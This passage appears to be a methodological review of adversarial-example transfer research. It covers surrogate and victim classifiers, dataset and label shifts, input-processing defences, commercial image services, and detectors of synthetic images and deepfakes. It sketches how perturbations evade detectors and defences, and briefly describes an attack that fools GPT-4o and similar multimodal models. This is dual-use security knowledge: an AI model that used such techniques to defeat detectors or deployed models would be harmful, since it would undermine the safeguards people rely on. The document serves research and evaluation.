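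Shared ImageNet pre-training can cancel the benefit of private data. To imitate a small private collection, Bortsova and colleagues trained victims on a tenth of one half of the data and surrogates on the other half. On retina images, a pre-trained victim's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and pre-training. A victim without pre-training fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, though a detector that scores 0.61 on clean images is of little use. But on lymph node images, where pre-training didn't improve clean performance, pre-trained victims were harder to fool in the main experiment and slightly easier in the small-data one.

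### Different sources, same labels

Two halves of one dataset are still very similar. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) instead collected images from two separate sources, Bing and Google, for three two-class tasks: cats or dogs, men or women, and bicycles or motorbikes. For each task and source, they trained three architectures, each with four ratios between the two classes, giving 72 models. They ran seven attacks on every ordered pair of models within a task, for a total of 12,096 tests.

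All seven attacks did better when surrogate and victim shared an architecture, even if their pictures came from different search engines. With different architectures, the attacks mostly failed. Alecci and colleagues also conclude that the source of the data matters, but the evidence they single out is weak. They compare attacks from Bing-trained to Google-trained models with the reverse. Because the source differs in both cases, this shows that one direction can be easier than the other, but doesn't measure what the attacker loses by not having the victim's source. They removed duplicates within each collection but don't mention removing them across collections, and two search engines may well return some of the same photographs. They also considered perturbation budgets of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77/255, far more than most transfer tests allow.

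The ratio between the classes also mattered. If men made up only 20% of the victim's training pictures, it was easy to make the victim mistake a man for a woman and very hard to do the reverse. Part of this difference may come from errors the victim would make even without an attack. Alecci and colleagues selected pictures that the surrogate labelled correctly, without requiring the same of the victim, and a model trained on few men will misclassify more of them.

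The term "cross-dataset" sometimes refers only to the test images. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, adapted the same framework to detectors of manipulated faces. They report that an iterated attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with the same dataset and architecture, 89.8% with a different architecture, 65.1% with a different dataset, and 66.7% with both different. But they trained every detector on the same dataset, FaceForensics++, so "a different dataset" here means only that the attacked faces came from another collection. In the 65.1% case, the surrogate and the victim are the same trained network, so the attack did not have to transfer between models. The lower rate shows that the attack worked less well on those faces, but it does not show whether an attacker needs the victim's training data.

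### No labels in common

Inkawhich and colleagues also removed the shared labels, and did so for targeted attacks, which should be the most affected. An attacker may want the victim to classify a picture as "spider" when the surrogate has no such class. They instead target a related class that the surrogate does have, such as "beetle". To choose it, they give the victim pictures from the surrogate's classes and record which labels it returns. Because this step queries the victim, the attack isn't a pure transfer attack, though the queries use only unaltered pictures.

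One test grouped ImageNet categories into 30 broader classes, with 15 for the surrogates and the other 15 for the victims. With a budget of 16/255, an attack on the surrogates' internal features that aimed for "small vehicle" made the victims classify 65.3% of pictures as "large vehicle". Aiming for "boat" produced that answer for only 2.1%. In a harder split with fewer related classes, the best result was 44.8%. An attack on the surrogates' class scores did far worse, reaching 6.2% for the small-to-large-vehicle pair. This fits the advantage feature-based generators showed on birds, cars and aircraft.

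Their largest test gives the best available estimate of what shared labels are worth. The surrogates were ImageNet classifiers and the victims were classifiers of scenes, trained on a collection called Places365. A few categories, such as "volcano" and "fountain", exist in both. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked eight of these and twelve scene categories with no exact ImageNet counterpart, such as "campsite", for which they aimed at "mountain tent". Averaging their results for the feature-based attack gives this comparison:

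| Target category | Victim gives the target label | Victim gives any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in both label lists (8) | 43.7% | 88.8% |
| Exists only in the victim's list (12) | 26.4% | 83.7% |

The models and their training data are the same in both rows, so neither can explain the difference. Without a shared label, the targeted attack's success rate fell by about two-fifths, but the victim's overall error rate hardly changed. The estimate is rough because success ranged from 6.6% to 59.5% among the twelve unshared categories, and the researchers had picked pairs that looked promising. Still, an untargeted attacker seems to have little need for the victim's labels.

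### Network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector classifies traffic as normal or malicious, usually from a table of measurements for each connection. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (WorldS4, July 2026) tested whether attacks made against one such detector also fool another. They trained a random forest and XGBoost, both decision-tree ensembles, on each of two public datasets, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, and tested attacks between all four resulting models. They found that 89% to 100% of attacks transferred between different models trained on the same dataset, but 5% to 44% transferred between models trained on different datasets, even though the researchers had reduced the inputs to ten measurements that both datasets contain.

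This is the largest effect of a change in training data in any of these studies. Changing the data mattered a great deal and changing the kind of model hardly mattered, which is the reverse of what Alecci and colleagues found for pictures. But both kinds of model are built from decision trees, so the change in architecture is small. The ranges also rest on few comparisons, because four models give only four ordered pairs of different models within a collection and eight between collections.

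The attack itself may widen the gap. Trees have no useful gradients, so Patil and colleagues used BoundaryAttack, which needs only the surrogate's decisions. It starts from an input that the surrogate misclassifies and moves it towards the original while the surrogate still misclassifies it. The result lies close to the surrogate's decision boundary, as did the examples Szegedy and colleagues made with unscaled perturbations, which rarely transferred. An attack that went further past the boundary might lose less effectiveness between collections.

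The two collections differ in more than their samples. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tested detectors on the same pair without adversarial changes, using F1, a score that reaches 1 when a detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. XGBoost scored above 0.99 when tested on the collection it was trained on. It scored 0.81 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on the CIC data, and 0.07 when trained on the CIC data and tested on UNSW-NB15.

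A detector that bad misses nearly all malicious traffic before anyone alters it. Counting those misses as successful attacks would inflate the transfer rate, while excluding them would base the rate on only the small and possibly unusual share of malicious traffic that the victim recognises. The choice of measurements also matters, since the score of 0.81 fell to 0.03 with a different set. The range of 5% to 44% is therefore good evidence that attacks transfer poorly between these two collections, but not that attackers generally need the victim's data. Patil and colleagues found that the collections occupy largely separate regions of the ten-measurement space.

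### Separating pictures, labels and architecture

No experiment so far varies shared pictures, shared labels and architecture independently. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) comes closest for the first two. It varies how many classes the two models share and what percentage of the pictures they share within those classes. But it divides the unshared classes between the models, so the number of classes each model learns changes with the overlap. With 100 classes in total, two models that share 50 would learn 75 each, while two that share none would learn 50 each. A better design would hold the number of classes per model fixed, since it may have affected the results of Jalwana and colleagues.

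One such design keeps a single kind of victim and varies the surrogate in three ways:

- **Training pictures:** the victim's own, others from the same source, or pictures from another source.
- **Labels:** the victim's, or a list with none in common.
- **Architecture:** the victim's, or one from another family.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. In some cells, the surrogate has the victim's pictures but different labels. This is impossible if each picture has only one label, so the experiment needs pictures with two unrelated labels, such as street photographs sorted both by weather and by type of building. One model can then learn to classify the weather and the other the buildings, from the same photographs.

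Existing tests leave those cells empty:

| Surrogate's training pictures | Same labels | No labels in common |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | Li and colleagues, Bortsova and colleagues | none |
| Others from the same source | Bortsova and colleagues | Inkawhich and colleagues, with different subjects in the pictures |
| From another source | Alecci and colleagues, Patil and colleagues | Inkawhich and colleagues |

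All surrogates should have the same number of training images and classes, and start from random weights. Adding shared pre-training as a fourth factor would double the design to 24 cells. The attack, the budget and the attacked images should stay the same throughout. An attack succeeds if it changes the victim's answer, chosen from the victim's own label list, from correct to wrong.

The surrogate and the victim are separately trained networks, so even the cell where everything is shared is a shifted test. Calculating a transfer gap requires a thirteenth test, in which the attacker has the victim network itself. If the victim and each kind of surrogate are trained five times, the experiment needs 65 networks, fewer than the 72 that Alecci and colleagues trained.

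## Image processing, defences and deployed services

An attack can fail even on the network it was built on if something changes the image before it reaches the network. Software rounds pixel values and compresses the file, the classifier's own code resizes and crops the image, and a camera changes the viewpoint and lighting. Some defences also alter the image on purpose.

### Saving, resizing and cropping

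Attacks usually compute pixel values as decimals, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving a picture as PNG rounds each value, which moves it by at most half a unit. That is 1/32 of a 16/255 budget but a quarter of a 2/255 budget, so rounding matters most for attacks with the smallest budgets. JPEG also discards fine detail. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test decimal images without saving them, and they recommend saving attacked images as PNG or JPG first. The two formats change the image differently, and JPEG's effect depends on its quality setting, so papers should state the format and, for JPEG, the quality setting.

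Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. Averaging two neighbouring pixels cancels a perturbation that raises one by 8 and lowers the other by 8, but preserves one that raises both by 8. Smooth perturbations should therefore survive resizing, blurring and compression better than fine-grained ones.

Many earlier studies fed attacked images straight into the victim or only resized them. Li and colleagues restored each victim's normal processing, which for ResNet-50 means resizing to 256 by 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224. This raised the victims' average accuracy by 1.6 points, removing about one error in eight. The direction of the change was similar for other surrogates and attacks. The attack may not have caused all of the errors that disappeared, because the researchers probably chose their test images with normal processing in place,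 and some victims may mislabel a few of the original images without it. Since an attacker can't know the victim's processing, Li and colleagues suggest resizing images to the surrogate's default size without cropping them.

### Building the attack on random transformations

An attacker who expects processing can include it in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as expectation over transformation (EOT). For a targeted attack, it looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

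$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[C(g(T(x+\delta)),\, t)\big].$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate, $t$ the label the attacker wants, $C$ the cross-entropy loss, and $\mathcal{T}$ a distribution of transformations such as random rotations or changes of brightness. The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, so each step draws $N$ transformations and follows the average gradient:

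$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\delta\, C(g(T_i(x+\delta)),\, t).$$

Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 0.1 on the upright picture but 6 when the picture tilts left or right, while another has a loss of 1 in all three positions. An ordinary attack selects the first perturbation, but EOT selects the second because its average loss is 1 instead of about 4. DI's random resizing and padding works on the same principle.

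The choice of $\mathcal{T}$ also determines which later tests count as matched. For an attack built using random rotations, a test on rotated pictures is matched, while one on compressed pictures is shifted.

### Disturbances the attacker did not plan for

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, tried to prepare an attack for disturbances it had never met. Their method, IGSA, repeats three steps:

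1. Draw 20 patterns of random noise and add each to the current adversarial image.
2. Shift each pattern in the direction that does most harm to the attack.
3. Adjust the perturbation so that the attack still works under these harmful patterns.

The attack is built only on noise, while the tests use blur, JPEG compression, rotation, resizing, and changes of perspective, contrast and brightness. In the main tests the attacker appears to have full access to the model, so only the processing shifts. Without any disturbance, most of the attacks reach nearly 100%. These are the targeted success rates on ResNet-34 at 16/255:

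| Attack | Blur | JPEG | Rotation by 10° | Resizing, rotation and perspective together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 0.3% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| DI | 91.7% | 93.8% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| BSR | 68.8% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| EOT | 91.7% | 100.0% | 40.3% | 22.9% |
| IGSA | 97.2% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 50.8% |

BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while building the attack, which probably explains why it matches IGSA on rotation but falls far behind on everything else. Testing only rotation would have made the two attacks look equally effective.

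IGSA's lead over EOT is less general than it appears in the table. Under the combined disturbance, IGSA only narrowly beat EOT on ViT (27.0% to 26.7%). Under a change of perspective alone, EOT did better on both ResNet-34 (33.3% to 27.8%) and ViT (43.6% to 21.6%). Zhang and colleagues don't say which transformations they used to build the EOT attack. If these included changes of perspective, the test matched the conditions EOT was built for but not those IGSA was built for.

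The sample also seems to be very small. Almost all the older attacks' scores on ResNet-34 are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 images and a margin of error of about 14 points at a rate of 50%. IGSA's scores of 97.2% and 50.8% don't fit that pattern, so they may come from a different set of images. (For VGG-19, the paper's rotation scores are identical to its resizing scores, so one column is probably a copy of the other.)

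Changes in lighting weakened attacks much less than changes in viewpoint. On ResNet-34, the plain attack still succeeded on 60.4% of images after a change in contrast and on 70.8% after a change in brightness, but on only 6.3% after a change in perspective. One likely reason is that a change in perspective moves and blends pixels, while the other two leave every pixel in place. These changes were simulated, and a real printer and camera would add colour errors, blur and noise all at once.

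Zhang and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks under harsher disturbances, such as rotation by 45 degrees. Even the plain attack succeeded against ResNet-34 on 78.6% of images, but a rotation that large can make a classifier fail without any attack. The paper gives no error rate for unattacked ImageNet images under the same disturbances, so the targeted results are more reliable evidence.

Their theoretical argument for IGSA is easy to misread. They calculate that EOT would need about 350 million times as many random samples to get equally close to the most harmful disturbance. In a space of $m$ dimensions, halving the distance to that disturbance by random sampling takes $2^m$ times as many samples. If a gradient step closes a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance, it therefore saves a factor of

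$$(1-\gamma)^{-m} = (1-10^{-4})^{-196{,}608} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{8}.$$

The step itself closes only a ten-thousandth of the distance. The ratio is huge because extra random samples hardly help in so many dimensions, and it doesn't mean the attack is millions of times better.

On an adversarially trained network, IGSA reportedly reached a 95% success rate with 15 samples instead of 320, a 21-fold reduction. But the same table lists only 89.7% for IGSA with 20 samples, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or very noisy. EOT reached 34.2% with 20 samples, so IGSA still has a large advantage.

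Preparing for noise also helped the attack transfer to new models. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding IGSA to DI raised success on ResNet-34 from 78.0% to 91.0% and on ViT from 66.4% to 89.6%. This fits the idea that examples in flat regions of the loss transfer better, since an attack that survives added noise must sit in a fairly flat region. But IGSA took about 17 times as long per attack as the plain iterated attack and 21 times as long as DI, so a fair test would let DI use as many copies of the picture as it can process in the same time.

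### Adversarial training and input processing

Jeong and colleagues tested the generator BIA, with and without their consistency method, against the three adversarially trained classifiers described earlier and three defences that process the input. Bit-depth reduction stores fewer shades of each colour, and random resizing and padding changes the picture's size and position before every prediction. The table gives attack success rates.

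| Defence | BIA | BIA with the consistency method |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 14.95% | 15.75% |
| Adversarially trained ViT | 11.72% | 11.95% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt | 10.26% | 10.65% |
| JPEG compression | 20.24% | 23.74% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 40.76% | 45.37% |
| Random resizing and padding | 44.59% | 51.63% |

Jeong and colleagues write that their method strengthens attacks against both kinds of defence. The average gain is 5.1 points against input processing but only 0.5 points against adversarial training, which is within the variation between training runs noted earlier. Their results also don't show how much input processing protects a classifier, because the table omits BIA's success on the same classifier without the processing.

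Input processing looks much less effective in the results from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, where the plain iterated attack succeeded on 100% of images after bit-depth reduction. The same attack never exceeded 79.6% on an undefended model other than the surrogate, so they probably put the processing in front of the surrogate itself. That would mean only the processing changed, whereas Jeong and colleagues also changed the model. At 16/255, mild processing alone offers almost no protection.

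Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report the error of adversarially trained models on unaltered images, which is missing from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. One such model mislabelled 22.2% of the original images and 22.1% of those altered by the plain attack, so the attack had no visible effect despite its published "success rate" of 22.1%. Most other attacks raised the model's error by less than 4 percentage points. This supports the earlier explanation of why weak attacks score about 40% on the adversarially trained model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

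Some attacks still transfer to adversarially trained models, however. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, raised the error from 22.2% to 62.0%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained model's error was 60.9% under OPS and 70.8% under DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate to push adversarial images away from the distribution of ordinary ones. If that model's clean error is 39%, as estimated earlier, and the attacks corrected none of its mistakes, OPS overturned about 36% of its correct labels and DRA about 52%.

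Most targeted attacks almost never succeed on the adversarially trained model. OPS appears to be an exception at 45.2%, although it reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Its scores on the defended models may include all wrong answers, not just the target class.

### Purifying the picture first

DiffPure adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean it before classification. The hope is that the perturbation disappears along with the noise. NRP instead trains a network specifically to remove adversarial perturbations. These are the shares of images that the defended classifiers mislabelled in the tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, at 16/255 with ResNet-50 as surrogate:

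| Attack | DiffPure | NRP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| Plain iterated attack | 13.1% | 78.9% |
| DI | 16.1% | 81.4% |
| RFA | 69.4% | 21.0% |
| BIA | 20.0% | 2.6% |
| LTP | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| CDA | 62.0% | 3.9% |

DiffPure and NRP have nearly opposite weaknesses, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the kind of perturbation each defence is made for. DiffPure removes fine-grained noise but leaves much of the smooth patterns that CDA produces, while NRP was trained on smoother perturbations and fails on fine-grained ones. Defences can therefore also fail to generalise.

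But smoothness can't be the whole explanation. BIA is also a perturbation generator and changes pictures nearly as much as CDA on average, yet it hardly gets past DiffPure. NRP's classifier also makes fewer mistakes on images altered by BIA or CDA than on unaltered ones, possibly because NRP damages pictures that have no perturbation to remove.

Wang and colleagues also tested DiffPure at 16/255. The plain attack scored 8.7% and LTP 26.0%, similar to the results above, but CDA scored 32.5%, about half its score there. The two groups may have used different versions of CDA or put different classifiers behind the defence. OPS, a per-image attack, scored highest at 88.9%, above every generator in either benchmark.

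### Attacks that know about the defence

In all these tests, the attacker built the images without modelling the particular defence. These tests measure how well an attack generalises to a change it wasn't built for. They can't show that the defended model is robust, because a real attacker may find out about the defence and include it in the optimisation. Against random resizing and padding, for example, the attacker can average gradients over many random sizes and positions, as EOT does. Against DiffPure, the attacker would run the purification during the attack and average over its random noise.

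If an attack that ignores the defence succeeds, the defence is weak at that budget, because an attacker who knows more can always use the same images. Failure is weaker evidence, since an adapted attack may still succeed.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found DiffPure's results surprising because its inventors had reported that it was more robust than adversarial training against adapted attacks with full access, and a simpler attack should not do better than those. They conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security and needs a proper evaluation. They report consistent patterns at a perturbation size of 8/255, but the results contradict the original claim only if that claim covers perturbations that large.

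The budget matters in the same way for PubDef, a defence trained specifically against transfer attacks from 24 public models. With changes of up to 16/255 allowed, LTP made it mislabel 99.3% of images, compared with 4.6% without an attack. That limit is four times the one in PubDef's own paper, so the result doesn't show how well the defence works within the paper's limit.

### Commercial image services

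Someone attacking a commercial service doesn't know its architecture, training data, processing or defences. Mao and colleagues tested four commercial image services in a large study in 2022, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note that studies of this kind had covered only attacks published before 2017, such as the single gradient-sign step.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision, with 100 images per attack. The service has its own list of labels, so they counted any change in its top label as a success. The plain iterated attack succeeded on 55% of images, DI on 65%, CDA on 86%, BIA on 88% and LTP on 94%.

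With 100 images, the margin of error is about 10 points at 55% and 5 points at 94%. LTP's lead over the plain attack is far too large to be due to chance, but most of the per-image attacks scored between 55% and 68% and can't be reliably ranked against each other.

It's also unclear how serious a changed label is. A switch from "dog" to the name of a breed would count as a success, and so might a switch between two equally good descriptions of a busy scene. LTP's perturbations are nearly twice as large as the plain attack's in average squared change, although both stay within the same per-pixel limit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report no test of the same pictures with ordinary noise of equal size, which would show how often the service's top label changes without an adversarial pattern.

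Researchers have since turned to commercial models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack repeatedly selects parts of a picture and makes their internal representation resemble that of a target image, or of parts of it. This is meant to give the perturbation meaningful details that models with different architectures will recognise. The success rate isn't comparable with the 94% for Google Cloud Vision, because a model that replies in sentences performs a different task, and someone has to decide which replies count as a success.

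Tests on a deployed service are hard to repeat because the company can replace the model, change how it resizes uploads, or add a filter without telling anyone. If one attack scores 55% in January and another scores 65% in March, the second may be stronger or the service may have changed. Researchers can reduce this problem by alternating the attacks within one session and sending the original images again each time. A later team could resend the saved files and compare the answers. If the answers to the originals differ, the service has changed, but even if they match, the company may have added a defence that acts only on attacked images.

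Unknown processing also makes a failed attack hard to interpret, because the service may have removed the perturbation before the model received it, or the model may have resisted it. Sending the same attacked picture at several sizes and in several file formats would show how sensitive the result is to processing, but not what the service does internally. Researchers can report a success rate for a given service on a given date, but they can't say which of the changed conditions produced it.

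## Tests that vary both the image source and the detector

A test on detectors of synthetic images can change the detector under attack, the generator that made the images, or both, while keeping the labels "real" and "synthetic". The tests on birds, cars and aircraft could not vary their shifts separately in this way.

### Four detectors and five image generators

Awad and colleagues chose detectors that examine different things:

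- GramNet is a small convolutional network that looks at texture.
- RINE combines features from several layers of CLIP's image encoder.
- D³ also uses CLIP, and compares a picture with a copy whose patches it has shuffled.
- SPAI is a transformer that has learned the frequency spectrum of real photographs and looks for departures from it.

The pictures came from BigGAN, VQDM, VAR and two versions of Stable Diffusion, with 4,000 training and 2,000 test images from each.

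The trained attack, Tricker, is a network that generates perturbations. Awad and colleagues trained one network for each of the 20 pairs of detector and image generator, and each network can be tested on all 20 pairs. Of these 400 combinations, 20 use the training pair, 60 change only the detector, 80 change only the image generator, and 240 change both. The two per-image attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, are recomputed for every picture, so they can be tested only in the 20 matched combinations and the 60 that change only the detector.

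The measure is recall, the share of synthetic images that the detector labels synthetic, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The threshold is fixed at 0.5, so an image whose estimated probability of being synthetic falls from 0.99 to 0.45 counts as missed, even if a lower threshold would still catch it. A lower threshold would also flag more real photographs, but the test set contains none, so the results can't show how many more.

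Recall averaged 90.36% before any attack. In the matched tests it fell to 0.71% under Tricker, 1.56% under MIG and 0.35% under MuMoDIG. The order of the three means little, because more than half of MIG's average comes from the pairing of GramNet and VAR mentioned earlier. Over the other 19 pairs, MIG averages about 0.7%, the same as Tricker. Tricker's figure may slightly overstate how well it works, because the researchers describe no separate set of images for deciding when to stop training.

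### A new image generator

For each detector and image generator, Awad and colleagues averaged the detector's recall after attacks by the four Tricker networks trained on the other image generators. The attack still worked in most cases. They single out D³ on BigGAN pictures as an exception, with a recall of 42.58%.

That figure is an average over four networks, so it could come from four mediocre attacks or from two good ones and two failures. Either way, the transfer gap for this pair is large, at least 28 points, because the 20 matched scores average 0.71% and so no single one can exceed 14.2%.

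BigGAN is the only generative adversarial network (GAN) among the five generators, so when Tricker is trained on the other four, its training data contains no GAN images. This is also true when the detector is GramNet, RINE or SPAI, so the difficulty seems to come from the combination of D³ and BigGAN. A test that varied only the detector or only the image source could easily have missed it.

Networks trained on VQDM pictures transferred best on average and did not need larger changes to do so. Against GramNet, they altered unfamiliar pictures about half as much, in average squared change, as matched networks altered familiar ones.

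### Reading a source-by-target matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each detector the attack was built on and a column for each detector it was tested on. The matrix below gives recall after Awad and colleagues doubled the width and height of the attacked images. This resizing alone hardly affects the detectors. Bold marks cells where the two detectors are the same. Each Tricker figure is an average over all 25 combinations of training and test image generators.

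| Attack and surrogate | D³ | GramNet | RINE | SPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| Tricker, built on D³ | **28.3%** | 61.3% | 25.7% | 76.9% |
| Tricker, built on GramNet | 84.1% | **9.8%** | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Tricker, built on RINE | 58.6% | 12.3% | **8.4%** | 86.8% |
| Tricker, built on SPAI | 88.1% | 97.9% | 91.2% | **9.1%** |
| MIG, built on D³ | **0.0%** | 0.2% | 7.2% | 79.7% |
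| MIG, built on GramNet | 76.6% | **6.4%** | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| MIG, built on RINE | 1.4% | 0.1% | **0.0%** | 64.7% |
| MIG, built on SPAI | 75.3% | 11.4% | 58.7% | **0.0%** |

Each row shows how useful a detector is as a surrogate, and each column shows how well a detector resists attacks built on other detectors. The column figures can only be interpreted alongside the detector's recall without an attack.

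An average over the whole matrix can hide large differences between surrogates. Tricker's twelve cross-detector cells average 72.5%, but that figure isn't typical of any of the four surrogates. Networks built on D³ or RINE lowered other detectors' recall by about 35 points on average, whereas those built on GramNet or SPAI never lowered it by more than 3 points and raised it in three of six cases.

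Comparing cells mirrored across the table's diagonal shows whether attacks transfer in both directions between two detectors. Without the enlargement, and with both the image generator and the detector changed, Tricker networks built on RINE cut GramNet's recall to 6.20%. Those built on GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.36%, marginally higher than with no attack. Between the two CLIP-based detectors, networks built on D³ left RINE's recall at 16.76%, and those built on RINE left D³'s at 47.81%.

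### Why transfer is lopsided

As noted earlier, gradient alignment can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. One likely cause is that some victim detectors are fragile. Even without an attack, JPEG compression at quality 75 cuts GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48%, while D³ and RINE lose less than 25 points and SPAI less than one. GramNet apparently relies on fine texture that compression destroys, and a perturbation aimed at another detector may destroy it too. But blurring raised GramNet's recall, and so did Tricker networks built on SPAI.

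The size of the perturbation is another candidate. The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, out of 255, for each detector attacked.

| Detector attacked | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 6.80 | 9.91 | 9.82 |
| GramNet | 6.38 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| RINE | 3.61 | 10.22 | 9.89 |
| SPAI | 6.16 | 6.91 | 1.71 |

Per-image attacks that make larger changes to the image tend to transfer better. MIG changes images very little when it attacks GramNet, and those attacks barely transfer. When it attacks SPAI, MIG makes changes four times as large as MuMoDIG's, and GramNet's recall is 11.4% on the resulting images, compared with 93.9% on MuMoDIG's.

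Tricker's networks make larger changes to images when built on GramNet than when built on RINE, but only those built on RINE transfer to the other detector. The GramNet networks probably alter texture that RINE ignores.

### Whether the three attacks are comparable

When only the detector changes, average recall is 67.96% under Tricker, 51.1% under MuMoDIG and 45.8% under MIG. Tricker, the trained attack, therefore looks clearly worse at fooling new detectors, but the three attacks worked under different limits.

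MIG and MuMoDIG have a per-pixel budget of 16/255. Tricker has no such cap. Its training loss penalises the overall size of the change instead:

$$L = -2\log p_{\text{real}}(x') + 5\,\mathrm{RMSE}(x, x').$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ is the surrogate's probability that the altered picture $x'$ is real, and RMSE is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1. Tricker can change a few pixels drastically if it leaves the rest unchanged, and its worst outputs contain ring-like marks and overbright patches.

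Tricker has no cap on its perturbation, but its penalty may restrict it more than a cap would. Its average change of 5.74 out of 255 adds about 0.11 to the loss, as much as the first term contributes when the surrogate is 94.5% sure the picture is real. Above that level of confidence, training can reduce the loss more by shrinking the perturbation than by pushing further past the surrogate's decision boundary. MIG has no such penalty, and its average squared change against RINE is eight times Tricker's.

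A fairer test would plot each attack's recall on new detectors against the size of the change it makes. Researchers could also train Tricker with a cap of 16/255 and no size penalty. Without such tests, the 22-point gap between Tricker and MIG can't be attributed to training an attack once rather than recomputing it.

A new image generator is a shift only for Tricker, which also complicates the comparison. MIG's 45.8% can be compared fairly with Tricker's 67.96%, from a test where the image generator was not new to Tricker either, but not with Tricker's results when both the generator and the detector changed.

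The same distinction affects two of the paper's claims about image processing. Awad and colleagues say that enlarging the images weakens Tricker on its own detector, where recall rises from 0.71% to 13.91%. Some of that rise may come from new image generators, because the lower figure covers only matched generators, while 20 of the 25 combinations behind the higher figure involve a new one. They also say that JPEG compression improves Tricker's transfer to new detectors, where recall falls from 67.96% to 54.78%. Recall is 55.07% with compression and no attack, so the attack contributes almost nothing there.

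### Reconstruction-based detectors

*Fragile Reconstruction* uses the image generator to produce each detector's training pictures, so changing the generator changes which detector is attacked but not the kind of picture being attacked.

The paper covers three detection methods that rebuild a picture with a generative model and measure the error, which is usually smaller for synthetic pictures than for photographs. DIRE measures the error in pixels, LaRE² in a compressed representation, and AEROBLADE after passing the picture through an autoencoder. Combining each method with each of four image generators gives twelve detectors. The attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, with a budget of 8/255, and alter both real and synthetic pictures.

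Accuracy fell to nearly zero in matched tests. When the method changed, usually along with the training source, average accuracy was between 49.3% and 52.0% for all six ordered pairs of methods. The paper treats this as strong transfer because random guessing would give 50%.

But a detector can score 50% on a test set that is half real and half synthetic either by labeling every image real, which misses all the synthetic ones, or by labeling every image synthetic, which catches them all. The paper reports that the attacked detectors do end up giving a single answer. To find out which one, the researchers showed the detectors images of pure noise. AEROBLADE labeled all of these images real, and a version of DIRE trained on pictures from the image generator ADM labeled them all synthetic.

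If attacked pictures have the same effect as noise images, AEROBLADE would miss every synthetic picture and that version of DIRE would flag every one. Their recall would be 0% and 100% respectively, but their accuracy would be the same. Reporting recall separately for real and synthetic pictures would show which detectors the attack evades and which it only makes useless.

The attacks still transfer broadly in the sense that the detectors stop working. Random noise of the same maximum size left DIRE and LaRE² with about 85% and 75% accuracy when FLUX generated the images, so the attacks do much more than disturb the picture. All three detectors depend on the same small signal, so they are more similar to each other than the four that Awad and colleagues chose. Against DIRE, the perturbation changed that signal by about 90% of its original size.

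### Protecting photographs from deepfake software

Adversarial attacks can also target the image generator. Someone who posts a photograph can add a perturbation meant to spoil any deepfake made from it. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such protections on eight deepfake generators, three that edit features such as age or hair and five that swap faces. They built protections on one generator and tested them on the others.

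Success here is a matter of degree, so they measure how much the protection changes the output. To allow for generators that are easy to disrupt, they divide the effect of a transferred protection by the effect of one built on the victim itself:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{effect on the victim of a protection built elsewhere}}{\text{effect on the victim of a protection built on it}}.$$

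Averages for the different protections and generators range from about 0.29 to 0.69. The lowest may represent hardly any transfer, because one of the benchmark's four main measures, BRISQUE, rates the quality of the output without comparing it with an unprotected one. A protection that did nothing could therefore score close to 1 on BRISQUE, which would give it an average of about 0.25 if the four measures count equally.

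Baek and colleagues found that effects usually dropped sharply on unfamiliar generators, and they concluded that a high matched score often signals overfitting. The efficiency ratio is weak evidence for that conclusion because it divides the transferred effect by the matched effect, so a strong matched effect lowers it. If one protection has a matched effect of 10 and a transferred effect of 4, and another has effects of 2 and 1.4, their ratios are 0.4 and 0.7. The first still protects the photograph better on the new generator, so readers need the absolute effects as well as the ratio.

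The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even in matched tests. On the generator DiffAE, the standard iterated attack changed the output's pixels about 22 times as much as NullSwap did, in mean squared error. But NullSwap, which targets the identity of the face and doesn't need access to the generator, did better for someone who doesn't want to appear in a fake. It roughly doubled the distance in identity between the person and the face in the output, while the iterated attack increased it by about 13%.

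Some of the measured effect may not come from the protection. On the face-swapping model DiffSwap, the pixel change under the iterated attack is 0.0046 whether or not the researchers blur, compress or add noise to the protected photograph. Either the paper reports the same measurement each time, or the change comes from randomness in DiffSwap. Running DiffSwap twice on an unprotected photograph would show which.

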